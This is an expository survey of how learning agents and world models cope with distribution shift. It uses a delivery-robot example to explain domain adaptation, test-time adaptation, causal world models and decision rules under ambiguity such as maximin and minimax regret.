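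*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, even under covariate shift, any algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can fail if the input distributions are far apart, or if no rule in its class does well in both settings. The first problem arises when a log has no snowy days, because it then contains no information about how snow affects the bridge, even if that effect has never changed. The paper also showed that reweighting the training data to resemble the target, a common remedy, can greatly help in one problem and do serious harm in another that the learner cannot distinguish from it.

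A guarantee needs some assumption about what stays the same when the environment changes, and causal knowledge is one source of such assumptions. An agent can also cross the bridge and find out, an option these theorems exclude. But it gets labels only for the actions it takes, and it may lose 40 minutes getting one.

### When decisions change the environment

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictors whose use shifts the data. Suppose a fleet's traffic damages the bridge, so that q is 0.1 + 0.2f, where f is the share of robots that cross. If the operator retrains the fleet each week on last week's closure rate, all the robots cross one week, which raises q to 0.3, and take the road the next, which lowers q to 0.1 and sends them back to the bridge. With half the fleet on each route, q is 0.2, both routes take 20 minutes and retraining changes nothing.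 Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. They proved that retraining converges to one if the data respond weakly enough to the predictor and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The fleet's abrupt switches violate these conditions. A stable point also isn't always the best one. Sending only a quarter of the fleet over the bridge would lower the average trip to about 19.4 minutes.

### Small visual changes defeat current models

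In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models withstand controlled changes. They tested LeWM, DINO-WM and a similar model called PLDM on the block-pushing task Push-T, using the cross-entropy method as the planner. In each trial, the start and goal were 25 steps apart in a recorded trajectory, and the planner had 50 steps to reach the goal. The table gives success rates in per cent.

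| Test condition | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories, nothing changed | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random-policy trajectories, nothing changed | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Same, new pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Same, new block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Same, new background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Same, new pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Same, new pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Same, new block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

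The second row is the fair baseline for the visual changes, because all of those tests used starts and goals from a random policy. These unfamiliar situations alone lowered DINO-WM's success by 72 points. For LeWM, a new background colour then lowered success from 50.8% to 6%, although the physics and the correct plan were the same. LeWM did better on green backgrounds than on most other colours. Maes and colleagues suggest this is because the target marker in the training images is green, so the model relies on particular colour contrasts.

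Total variation (TV) distance is a poor guide to this kind of damage. No training image has the new background, so the TV distance between the old and new images is 1, its maximum. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish repainting the background from a change that makes the task impossible.

Maes and colleagues also tested whether prediction error can be used to identify which plans will fail. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, ranging from the expert training data to random trajectories with every visual factor changed. Average error rose as conditions became less familiar, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, for both LeWM and PLDM. They conclude that failure comes mainly from unfamiliar inputs rather than from the size of the prediction error.

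Another explanation is that averaging over a trajectory hides the few errors that matter. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video game Pong. An agent that scored 21 in its world model scored 15 in a version of the game where the screen sometimes went black. The blackouts affected 15 steps, but only two of those steps caused the loss, and the effect came more than 50 steps later. Li and colleagues found these two by replacing blocks of real transitions with the model's and replaying the game. They discarded blocks that didn't change the score and halved the rest, which took 11 rounds for about 1,860 steps. This method needs a recording of the failure, so it can't warn the agent beforehand.

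### Updating the model while it acts

Test-time adaptation updates a model during deployment. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), the agent carries out the first part of its plan, then compares the image code its model predicted with the code of the image it sees. It adjusts the model with one gradient step and plans again. Each update uses the five latest transitions and changes only a few layers. The agent restores the original model at the start of every episode.

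Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of shift. Adaptation nearly doubled the success rate on blocks with unfamiliar shapes. In unfamiliar mazes, adapting the last block of the predictor raised a gradient-based planner's success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, and adapting the first block instead raised it to 78.7%. Adaptation also clearly helped under blur, noise and poor lighting. It brought only modest gains when they painted the block or the target marker red, probably because the model uses colour to tell the two apart.

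Changing the agent's dynamics in a familiar maze reduced success surprisingly little. Cutting the agent's mass to a fifth, or increasing damping twentyfold, lowered the unadapted model's success rate from about 83% to between 76% and 82%. Adapting the model raised the rate by at most 6 percentage points. The model receives three recent frames and may be able to infer from them how the agent now moves.

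Adaptation helps even without a shift, because it also corrects learning error. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 trajectories with one shape, adaptation raised success on that same shape from 28.1% to 60.8%. They acknowledge that adaptation can't fully make up for features missing from the model's original training.

Learning only from recent outcomes has a further weakness. Suppose the robot has switched to the road during the repairs and q later falls back to 0.1. Its predictions for the road are perfect, so there is no error to correct, and it never tries the bridge again. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with OpTTA, which adds a second term to the loss:

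loss = prediction error on observed transitions + α × predicted distance to the goal.

The predicted distance is an average over the plans that the planner has just considered. The update keeps those plans fixed and changes the model so that it predicts a higher chance of their reaching the goal. A robot with this loss would lower its estimate of q until it tried the bridge again. If the estimate was then too low, the next observations would correct it. The idea comes from a 1982 method in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that controls systems while learning how they behave.

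Mete and colleagues tested three models under seven kinds of image corruption, new colours and shapes, and changes in mass and damping. When they adapted only the predictor, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 points, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's loss. OpTTA did best with a model trained to make its image codes follow straighter paths. On corrupted Push-T images, this model succeeded 47.8% of the time without adaptation, 58.3% with AdaJEPA's loss and 74.0% with OpTTA. Much of that 26.2-point gain from OpTTA may not be recovery from the shift, because OpTTA also raised the same model's success rate by 23.2 points on uncorrupted images. On corrupted TwoRoom images, both forms of adaptation lowered the success rate, from 61.0% to about 57%.

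When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the new term to make the model pessimistic, success on darkened Push-T images fell to 32.7%, below the 44.7% achieved with AdaJEPA's loss. Pessimism is useful with a fixed log because the agent can't check a promising prediction before relying on it. These agents could check, and a failed attempt used up only one of their 30 chances to replan. Optimism would set the delivery robot back further, since it loses 40 minutes whenever it finds the bridge closed. Neither AdaJEPA nor OpTTA has a guarantee on return or regret after a shift.

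### Fine-tuning the model or the policy

An agent that acts through a trained policy may have to update the policy as well as the model. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *AdaWM*, using the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a system for 12 hours on right turns in moderate traffic, then fine-tuned it for an hour on roundabouts, left turns or denser traffic. One of these tests took place in a different town. The tests changed the driving task but not the physics of the car.

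The AdaWM analysis splits prediction error into learning error on the old task and the shift between tasks. It bounds the loss in performance by a sum that grows with two total variation distances, one between the old and new dynamics and one between the old policy and the best policy for the new task. During fine-tuning, AdaWM estimates how mismatched the model and the policy are to the new task, and updates whichever seems to contribute more to the loss.

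At the roundabout, AdaWM succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 60% when the researchers fine-tuned only the model and 72% when they fine-tuned only the policy. Its lead over other driving systems was larger, but Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune those systems for the new tasks, so that comparison mostly shows the benefit of fine-tuning at all. The theorem limits how much the shift can reduce performance, but it doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will reverse the loss.

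### Rejecting surprising observations

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treat a prediction error as a possible sensor fault, whereas the methods so far treat it as a reason to change the model. Their method, WISER, measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the state the model infers with the new observation and the state it predicted beforehand. An agent with several sensors looks for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. An agent with one camera rejects an image if the model still reconstructs it unusually badly after an attempt to remove the noise. The agent then acts on the predicted state until a usable image arrives.

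Zollicoffer and colleagues tested WISER on glare, blocked views, jitter and other sensor faults in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In CARLA, it kept the agent's rewards high as up to five sensors failed, although at least one sensor always worked. When they corrupted 75% of the input frames for Cosmos, a video-generating world model, WISER raised the average quality score of Cosmos's output from 0.755 to 0.810. They did not test changed dynamics, and WISER has no formal guarantee.

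Changed dynamics could make this protection harmful. During the repairs, an image of a barrier across the bridge is surprising because the model predicts that the bridge will be open. A robot that rejects the image will keep heading towards the barrier, while one that adapts its model will learn from it. But if the camera is broken, adapting the model is a mistake. A single surprising image fits both explanations, just as the longer queues did. Independent evidence can help to distinguish them. For example, a traffic report of the closure would make a camera fault much less likely.

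### Training in many environments

A designer can also prepare for change by training in many randomly varied simulations, a technique called domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Variety also helped in the AdaJEPA experiments, where spreading 16,000 training trajectories over four block shapes instead of one raised success on unseen shapes from 45.8% to 51.9%, with adaptation in both cases.

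Randomizing the training environments doesn't by itself protect an agent from changed dynamics. If a designer draws q uniformly between 0 and 0.3, the bridge takes 17.5 minutes on average, so a robot that must always choose the same route learns to cross. Where q is 0.3, crossing takes an average of 5 minutes longer than the road. A robot that remembers recent crossings can learn to start with the bridge and switch to the road after too many closures.

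Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy's memory of earlier steps is important in domain randomization. They also bounded how far a policy trained this way, without any real data, can fall short of the best policy for the real environment. Their guarantee requires the real environment to be one that the simulator can produce. If every simulated bridge closes at random, the guarantee doesn't cover a real bridge that closes whenever the robot approaches.

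## Does robustness to many shifts require a causal model?

Guarantees for a changed environment, such as the bounds for domain adaptation, depend on assumptions, and a causal model is one way to state them. It describes which parts of the environment influence which others, so a planner can work out the effects of an intervention, in which something outside the system changes one part and leaves the rest alone. A predictive model gives the probabilities of events in the training environment, while a causal model also gives their probabilities under interventions.

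### A warning light with two explanations

Suppose there is a warning light where the routes to the bridge and the road split. The bridge is closed on 10% of mornings. The light is on for 90% of the mornings when the bridge is closed and 10% of the mornings when it is open. It is therefore on for 18% of all mornings, and the bridge is closed on half of those. When the light is on, the bridge trip takes 35 minutes on average, so the robot should take the road. When the light is off, the probability of a closure is about 0.012, so the robot should take the bridge.

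Then a fault leaves the light permanently on. If closures turn the light on, through a sensor in the barrier, the fault has no effect on the bridge. If the light causes closures, because the barrier comes down whenever the lamp's circuit is live, the bridge will now be closed on half of all mornings.

| | Light reports closures | Light causes closures |
|---|---|---|
| Closure probability when a working light is on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
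| Closure probability after the light sticks on | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average bridge trip after the light sticks on | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Best route | Bridge | Road |

The robot can't tell from its log which explanation is right. Under both, the light is on with the bridge closed on 9% of mornings, on with the bridge open on 9%, off with the bridge closed on 1%, and off with the bridge open on 81%. Even if a model matched these frequencies exactly after a million mornings, the robot would still have to guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses 5 minutes per trip if the light reports closures and 15 if the light causes them.

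Someone could answer the question much faster with an experiment. They could switch the light on for 10 mornings, whatever the state of the bridge, and conclude that the light causes closures if the bridge is closed on at least three of them. This test is wrong about 7% of the time if the light only reports closures, and about 5% of the time if it causes them.

The usual formal causal model is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete outcome. To predict the effect of forcing a variable to some value, one deletes that variable's factor from the product and keeps the others. If closures turn the light on, the product is P(closure) × P(light | closure), and forcing the light on deletes the second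 factor, so the probability of a closure stays at 0.1. If the light causes closures, the product is P(light) × P(closure | light). Forcing the light on then deletes the first factor, and the probability of a closure is 0.5.

### From robust decisions to a causal model

A robot with the right causal model would handle the stuck light correctly, but there might be other ways to do so. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent that copes with many shifts must have learned a causal model, however its designers trained it. They point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 establishes only that some optimal controller responds deterministically to the system's state, and that response could be trivial. People often cite the theorem as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

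In this setting, an agent observes some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision, which affects its utility, the number it tries to maximise. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and has to decide well without retraining. The interventions are local, so they change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as forcing the light on or reversing it. They also include mixtures, in which chance determines which intervention happens. Local interventions are possible in any causal graph, whereas a rule that made closures depend on the light would create a loop if the light already depended on closures.

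Richens and Everitt also assume that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. If the road took only 5 minutes, the robot could always take it and would need no information about the bridge.

Their first theorem concerns agents that choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, those choices determine the causal graph and probabilities for all variables that influence utility, directly or indirectly. The second theorem allows the agent a regret of up to δ against the best policy for each shifted environment. The agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

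The third theorem is the converse. An agent with the true causal model can find the best policy for any utility function and any known intervention, local or not. If each probability in the model is off by at most a small ε, the regret is at most a constant times ε.

### Finding the point where the decision switches

The proof uses the agent's choices to measure probabilities. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a closure is when the light is stuck on, but can observe only the robot's choice of route. That choice alone shows whether the probability is above or below 0.2. The experimenter can get the exact figure by mixing the stuck light with a second intervention with known travel times.

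If the light causes closures, the robot takes the road when the light is stuck. The experimenter therefore tells it that the light will be stuck on in any case, and that with probability 1 − m a crew will also hold the bridge open. Let Δ be the average time by which the bridge is slower than the road when only the light is stuck. With the crew there, the bridge is 10 minutes faster. The two routes are equally good when

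mΔ − 10(1 − m) = 0.

The experimenter varies m and finds that the robot switches routes at m = 0.4. Solving the equation gives Δ = 15, so the bridge takes 35 minutes and the closure probability is 0.5.

If the light only reports closures, the robot crosses when the light is stuck, so the crew has to hold the bridge closed, which makes the bridge 40 minutes slower than the road. The robot then switches at m = 8/9, which gives Δ = −5 and a closure probability of 0.1. Repeating the procedure with the light stuck off shows whether the light causes closures. The closure probability stays at 0.1 if the light only reports them and falls to 0.012 if it causes them.

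The robot's choices also show whether closures affect the light. Suppose the crew holds the bridge closed with probability m and open otherwise, and the robot can see only the light. A light that reports closures is nine times as likely to be on when the bridge is closed, so a robot that sees it on will take the road once m exceeds about 0.03. If the light causes closures, the crew's action doesn't affect the light, so the robot will keep crossing until m reaches 0.2.

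For larger environments, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect utility and work back to their causes. They change one variable at a time while holding most of the others fixed. The agent's decision can therefore show how two variables are related even when nobody can observe either of them, if someone can intervene on both.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If the light causes closures, the two routes in the first experiment differ by 25m − 10 minutes. A robot that may lose up to 1 minute could switch anywhere between m = 0.36 and m = 0.44, and the experimenter would then estimate the closure probability at between 0.45 and 0.56 instead of 0.5. If the robot may lose only 0.1 minutes, the estimate lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so reducing the regret to a tenth also reduces the error to about a tenth.

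This margin can hide weak causal links. If the light raised the closure probability by only 0.001, a robot that ignored the light would lose very little, so the experimenter might not find the link. The method keeps a link only when the errors can't explain the difference, so it may miss real links but never adds false ones.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The procedure had to find the direction of causation from the agent's decisions alone. When the agent's permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions, the procedure found the correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

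Richens and Everitt simulated the agent instead of training one. They calculated the best decision from the true environment, then let the agent choose at random whenever the other decision was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore shows that the extraction method tolerates errors in very small environments, but not that any existing AI system is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

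### What the theorem requires

The theorem shows that the agent's policy, taken over all the interventions, contains the same information as a causal model. The agent doesn't have to store a causal graph or reason with one. It could instead use a huge table listing the best route for every possible intervention.

The agent must be robust to local interventions on every relevant variable, which is a demanding condition. An agent that faces fewer kinds of shift may need to know less. Suppose the warning light can fail only by getting stuck off. When it is stuck, the bridge takes 15 minutes on average if the light indicates closures and 10.6 minutes if it causes them. The robot should take the bridge in both cases, so it can be perfectly robust to this fault without knowing which explanation is true.

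"Almost all environments" excludes cases that depend on an exact coincidence. For example, roadworks might make the road's travel time more variable without changing its average. The roadworks would then never affect the best route, so we could learn nothing about them from the robot's choices. If the environment's probabilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, such coincidences would have probability zero.

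The agent also knows which intervention has occurred. This assumption doesn't weaken the argument that a causal model is necessary, because an agent that copes without this information would cope equally well if it received it and ignored it. But the assumption does limit the third theorem's guarantee, because a robot with a perfect causal model still has to find out that the light is stuck.

The theorems also imply that some kinds of transfer are impossible without causal evidence. If a learner could turn a log of the working light into good decisions under every intervention, the direction of causation could be worked out from those decisions. The log doesn't contain that information, so no such learner exists without further assumptions. Data from the new environment can help even if the robot never crosses the bridge. If the robot knows that repairs have raised the closure rate to 30%,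 it can infer the direction of causation from how often the light is on. A light that reports closures will be on for 34% of mornings, while one that causes them will still be on for 18%.

### Decisions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence any of the variables that matter for utility. The delivery robot meets this condition if its route has no effect on whether the bridge is open, but not if the robot is heavy enough to damage the bridge. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, considers the assumption a serious restriction because many real tasks violate it, and gives the example of a sprinkler controller, whose decision affects utility by changing how wet the lawn is.

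Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, dropped the assumption that an agent's actions don't affect its environment. They proved that an agent able to adapt to shifts must still have learned the causal model. They also applied the result to sequences of decisions with incomplete observations. In environments with several agents, they identified conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to recover the whole model and derive optimal policies for the others.

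*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a workshop paper on the same problem, describes a version of the algorithm in detail. This version again looks for the mixture at which the agent's decision switches. In one example, an agent scores by matching a yes-or-no variable Y, which depends on another variable X that the agent's decision can affect. The experimenter mixes an intervention that forces X to 0 with one that forces Y to 1. The agent switches when the first intervention has a probability of 5/7, which implies that Y is 0 in 70% of cases when X is 0.

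This version requires an agent that always chooses optimally. The experimenter must also know the utility function and which variables are directly connected to the decision. The algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision affects directly. In the case of a heavy robot, for example, the algorithm could recover how damage to the bridge leads to closures, but not how much damage each crossing does.

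### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals in a single environment that never changes, its policy determines an approximate model of that environment. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because an agent can respond directly to the world.

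The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the depot and then crossing the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, meaning that its probability of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For every transition probability P, the error of the recovered model is then at most

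√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses the agent's choice between two options. Suppose an experimenter lets the robot aim to find the bridge closed either at most k times or more than k times in its next 100 crossings, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. The robot can't influence the closures, so it should choose whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the closure probability is 0.1, the chance of more than 9 closures is 55% and the chance of more than 10 is 42%. The robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between k = 9 and k = 10, so the experimenter can infer that the closure probability is about 0.1.

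With P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.045. An agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 has the same bound if it can handle goals of up to 901 steps. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the bridge floods on 1 in 1,000 crossings, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps could be wrong about that probability by up to 0.0047, nearly five times its true value, so it could treat floods as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state need not contain a model. It can choose the best action without representing how likely any outcome is.

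Their proof requires an agent that doesn't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that do, provided that their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two goals every time and reveal nothing about the environment. Randomisation also weakens the bound on the error, which rises from 0.032 to 0.054 for P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and goals of 201 steps.

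Cifuentes also found a simpler set of questions for agents that don't randomise. The experimenter asks the robot to choose between two goals: finding the bridge closed once, or finding it open s times in a row. If the closure probability is 0.1, an optimal robot prefers the open goal when s is 21 and the closed goal when s is 22. These two choices show that the closure probability is between 0.099 and 0.103. In general, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the original bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

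The extension to partial observation is harder to interpret. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent may achieve a goal without ever knowing it. Apart from its first choice, the agent can do no better in these tests than move at random until the right situation arises. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might also fail if the agent earned less for succeeding slowly.

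*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents with low average regret over a range of tasks. It treats predictions as bets to show that such agents must represent how their actions change the environment. When they can't observe the whole environment, they also need a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what they can't see.

Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes proved that an agent competent at many goals is robust to shift, and the warning light example shows why their theorems can't establish this. As long as the light works, the robot's actions have the same effects whether the light indicates closures or causes them, so one robot could achieve every goal equally well in both environments. When the light sticks on, the robot should cross if the light only indicates closures and take the road if it causes them, but the robot can't determine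 which is the case from its model of the old transitions. A robot that could operate the light itself would need to learn the light's effects, because they would be among the effects of its own actions.

### Planning when the shift is unknown

An agent with a causal model can sometimes identify a shift while it acts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a method for agents that can't observe the whole state. The designer lists the interventions that might have occurred and gives each a prior probability. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the intervention, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

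Suppose the delivery robot's model correctly represents the light as reporting closures and assigns a 10% probability to the light having become permanently stuck on. A working light is on 18% of mornings, and a stuck light is on every morning. If the light is on one morning, the probability of a fault rises to 38%. The closure probability is then 0.35, so the robot takes the road. If the light is on again the next morning, the probability of a fault rises to 77% and the closure probability falls to 0.19, so the robot crosses. If the light instead caused closures, the closure probability would be 0.5 on both mornings, whether or not the light was stuck, and the robot should keep taking the road.

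Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that, even with this extra uncertainty, the best achievable value still forms a convex surface made of flat pieces. If s is the probability that a lit light is stuck, the bridge takes 35 − 20s minutes on average and the road takes 20. Each plan's expected time is a straight line in s, and the best plan is the one with the lower line, so the robot should cross the bridge when s is above 0.75. The flat pieces and convex shape remain with more states and longer plans. Standard planning algorithms rely on this shape, so they still apply, although the number of pieces can grow quickly as plans get longer.

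Their paper contains no experiments, and the method relies on the designer's causal model and list of interventions. If the actual change isn't on the list, the robot will assign its probabilities to the wrong explanations. Some changes also can't be identified from the frequencies they produce. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails.

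### Whether an explicit causal graph helps

The theorems describe the information in an agent's policy, but they do not settle whether designers should build a causal graph into the model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) tested this with simulated teams of agents. Recordings of experts can mislead a model because the experts' actions are closely correlated. The model might learn that a car moves because the car next to it moves, when both are responding to a green light.

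Ghosh and colleagues weakened these links by replacing a share of each expert's actions with random ones. They then used statistical tests to estimate which variables influence which others, and gave their model a mask that reduces the influence of inputs without a causal link. They compared it with a similar unmasked model on tasks such as opening two doors in the right order and passing in a narrow corridor.

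As the share of random actions increased, the estimated graphs became more accurate and the models predicted better when the agents followed unfamiliar, adversarial policies. On a navigation task, the prediction error fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, however, Ghosh and colleagues found no relationship between graph accuracy and prediction error when they compared models trained with the same share of random actions. The random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the agents could observe everything, the model without a mask predicted just as well. Recording more demonstrations with the same share of random actions made little difference.

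These results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, since a network can learn causal relationships from varied actions without an explicit graph. The tests with unfamiliar policies also involved policy-induced shift, because the environment's rules stayed the same. The mask did help when agents had incomplete observations or the environment's layout changed, but a mask with deliberate errors was worse than no mask.

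Random actions can be expensive and dangerous outside a simulator. If one action in ten is random, three agents will all act randomly at the same moment only once in a thousand steps. Ghosh and colleagues' bound therefore implies that a team of three needs about 100 times as many recordings as a single agent to reach the same accuracy. Very high shares of random actions also made some models worse when the environment changed. Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding uniformly random actions to real systems without a separate safety mechanism.

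## How should one choose when no single probability model can be trusted?

An agent with a causal model can predict the effects of each possible change in its environment, but may have no good reason to assign any of those changes a particular probability. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation, but disagree about which are reasonable.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

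In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form such a group. The delivery robot faces risk in an ordinary season, when its operator can count bridge closures over hundreds of mornings. It faces uncertainty when engineers begin a kind of repair the bridge has never had. Knight thought the distinction made no practical difference to someone deciding an isolated case, because people turn their opinion into odds and treat those odds like any other probability.

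Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a pair of common choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if they draw a red ball than if they draw a black one, which implies that they think red is more likely than black. But most also prefer winning on "black or yellow" to winning on "red or yellow". Since yellow wins in both of these bets, this implies that they think black is more likely than red.

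These people prefer the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Many kept their choices after thinking them over, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory of rational choice rules those choices out.

Savage's theory has seven axioms. The important one here is the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any event in which both options give the same result. A yellow ball pays nothing under either of the first two bets and $100 under either of the other two, so it shouldn't affect either choice. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven axioms acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility.

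### A range that more data won't narrow

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how even unlimited data can leave an analyst with a range of probabilities. Suppose a sensor has monitored the bridge for thousands of mornings. It reported the bridge closed on 5% of them and open on 70%, and sent no report on the other 25%. The closure probability q is 0.05 if the bridge was open on all the mornings without a report, and 0.3 if it was closed on all of them. More mornings of the same kind would not narrow this range.

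Storms might both close the bridge and cut off the sensor, and the log can't be used to rule this out, so the data may not be missing at random. Analysts often assume that such data are, and on that assumption q would be 5/75, or about 0.07.

For q between 0.05 and 0.3, the bridge route takes between 12.5 and 25 minutes on average and the road takes 20, so neither route is better for every value of q. Decision theorists also call an uncertainty set like this one a credal set. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) describes a cautious rule for such sets, called maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option beats it under every model. Maximality would reject a detour of 26 minutes but keep both the bridge and the road, so it doesn't settle which of the two the robot should take.

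### Four rules for choosing a route

Write w(c, s) for the welfare that action c brings in state s. For the robot, the state is the value of q and welfare is minus the average number of minutes. Someone who follows Savage puts a probability π(s) on each state and chooses the action with the largest value of

Σ π(s) w(c, s).

The bridge's average time rises linearly with q, so only the mean of these probabilities matters for a single trip. A Bayesian whose mean for q is 0.1 predicts 15 minutes for the bridge and crosses it, while one whose mean is 0.22 predicts 21 minutes and takes the road.

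Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, also considered people who have no such probabilities. He thought it generally reasonable for them to use the maximin rule, which selects the action with the best worst case:

max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].

The bridge's worst case is 25 minutes and the road's is 20, so the robot takes the road. Only the top of q's range affects this choice, so the robot would still take the road if q could be as low as zero.

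Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, minimax regret. It measures regret in each state against the best action available there, and selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over c of {max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]}.

If the robot crosses the bridge, its regret is at most 5 minutes, reached when q is 0.3. If it takes the road, its regret is at most 7.5 minutes, reached when q is 0.05. Crossing has the smaller maximum, so the robot crosses. With only these two routes, the rule gives the same answer as treating the midpoint of the range, 0.175, as the true value of q.

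A robot can reduce its maximum regret further by randomising. Manski's formula for dividing people between two treatments gives the bridge a share of 7.5/(7.5 + 5), or 60%. If q is 0.05, the 40% of trips that go by road lose 7.5 minutes each, an average of 3 minutes across all trips. If q is 0.3, the 60% that cross the bridge lose 5 minutes each, which also averages 3. A fleet can get the same result by sending 60% of its robots over the bridge. Randomising doesn't help under maximin, because at q = 0.3 every additional crossing makes the average trip longer.

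Manski argues that rules for learning from data should also be judged by regret. Medical researchers commonly keep an existing treatment unless a trial gives a statistically significant result in favour of the new one. This convention limits the probability of one kind of mistake but doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. With two options, expected regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss. For the earlier robot that learned from 100 crossings when q was 0.25, this is about 0.1 × 2.5 minutes, or 0.25 minutes. Manski and two colleagues have used minimax regret to compare climate policies under several climate models, instead of averaging the models into one forecast.

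The fourth rule accounts for Ellsberg's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that someone facing the urn has too little information to form one set of probabilities. This person therefore considers a set C of them and judges each option f by its lowest expected utility:

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

For the urn, C contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. In the first choice, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for "red" and 0 for "black". In the second, it is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore selects "red" and then "black or yellow", as most people do.

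Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms, as Savage had done for his. Their axioms differ from Savage's mainly in how they treat mixtures. Suppose a second urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a chance of one half, whatever the urn contains. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two equally good bets can't produce a better one. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened that axiom to cover only mixtures with a fixed outcome, and added an axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

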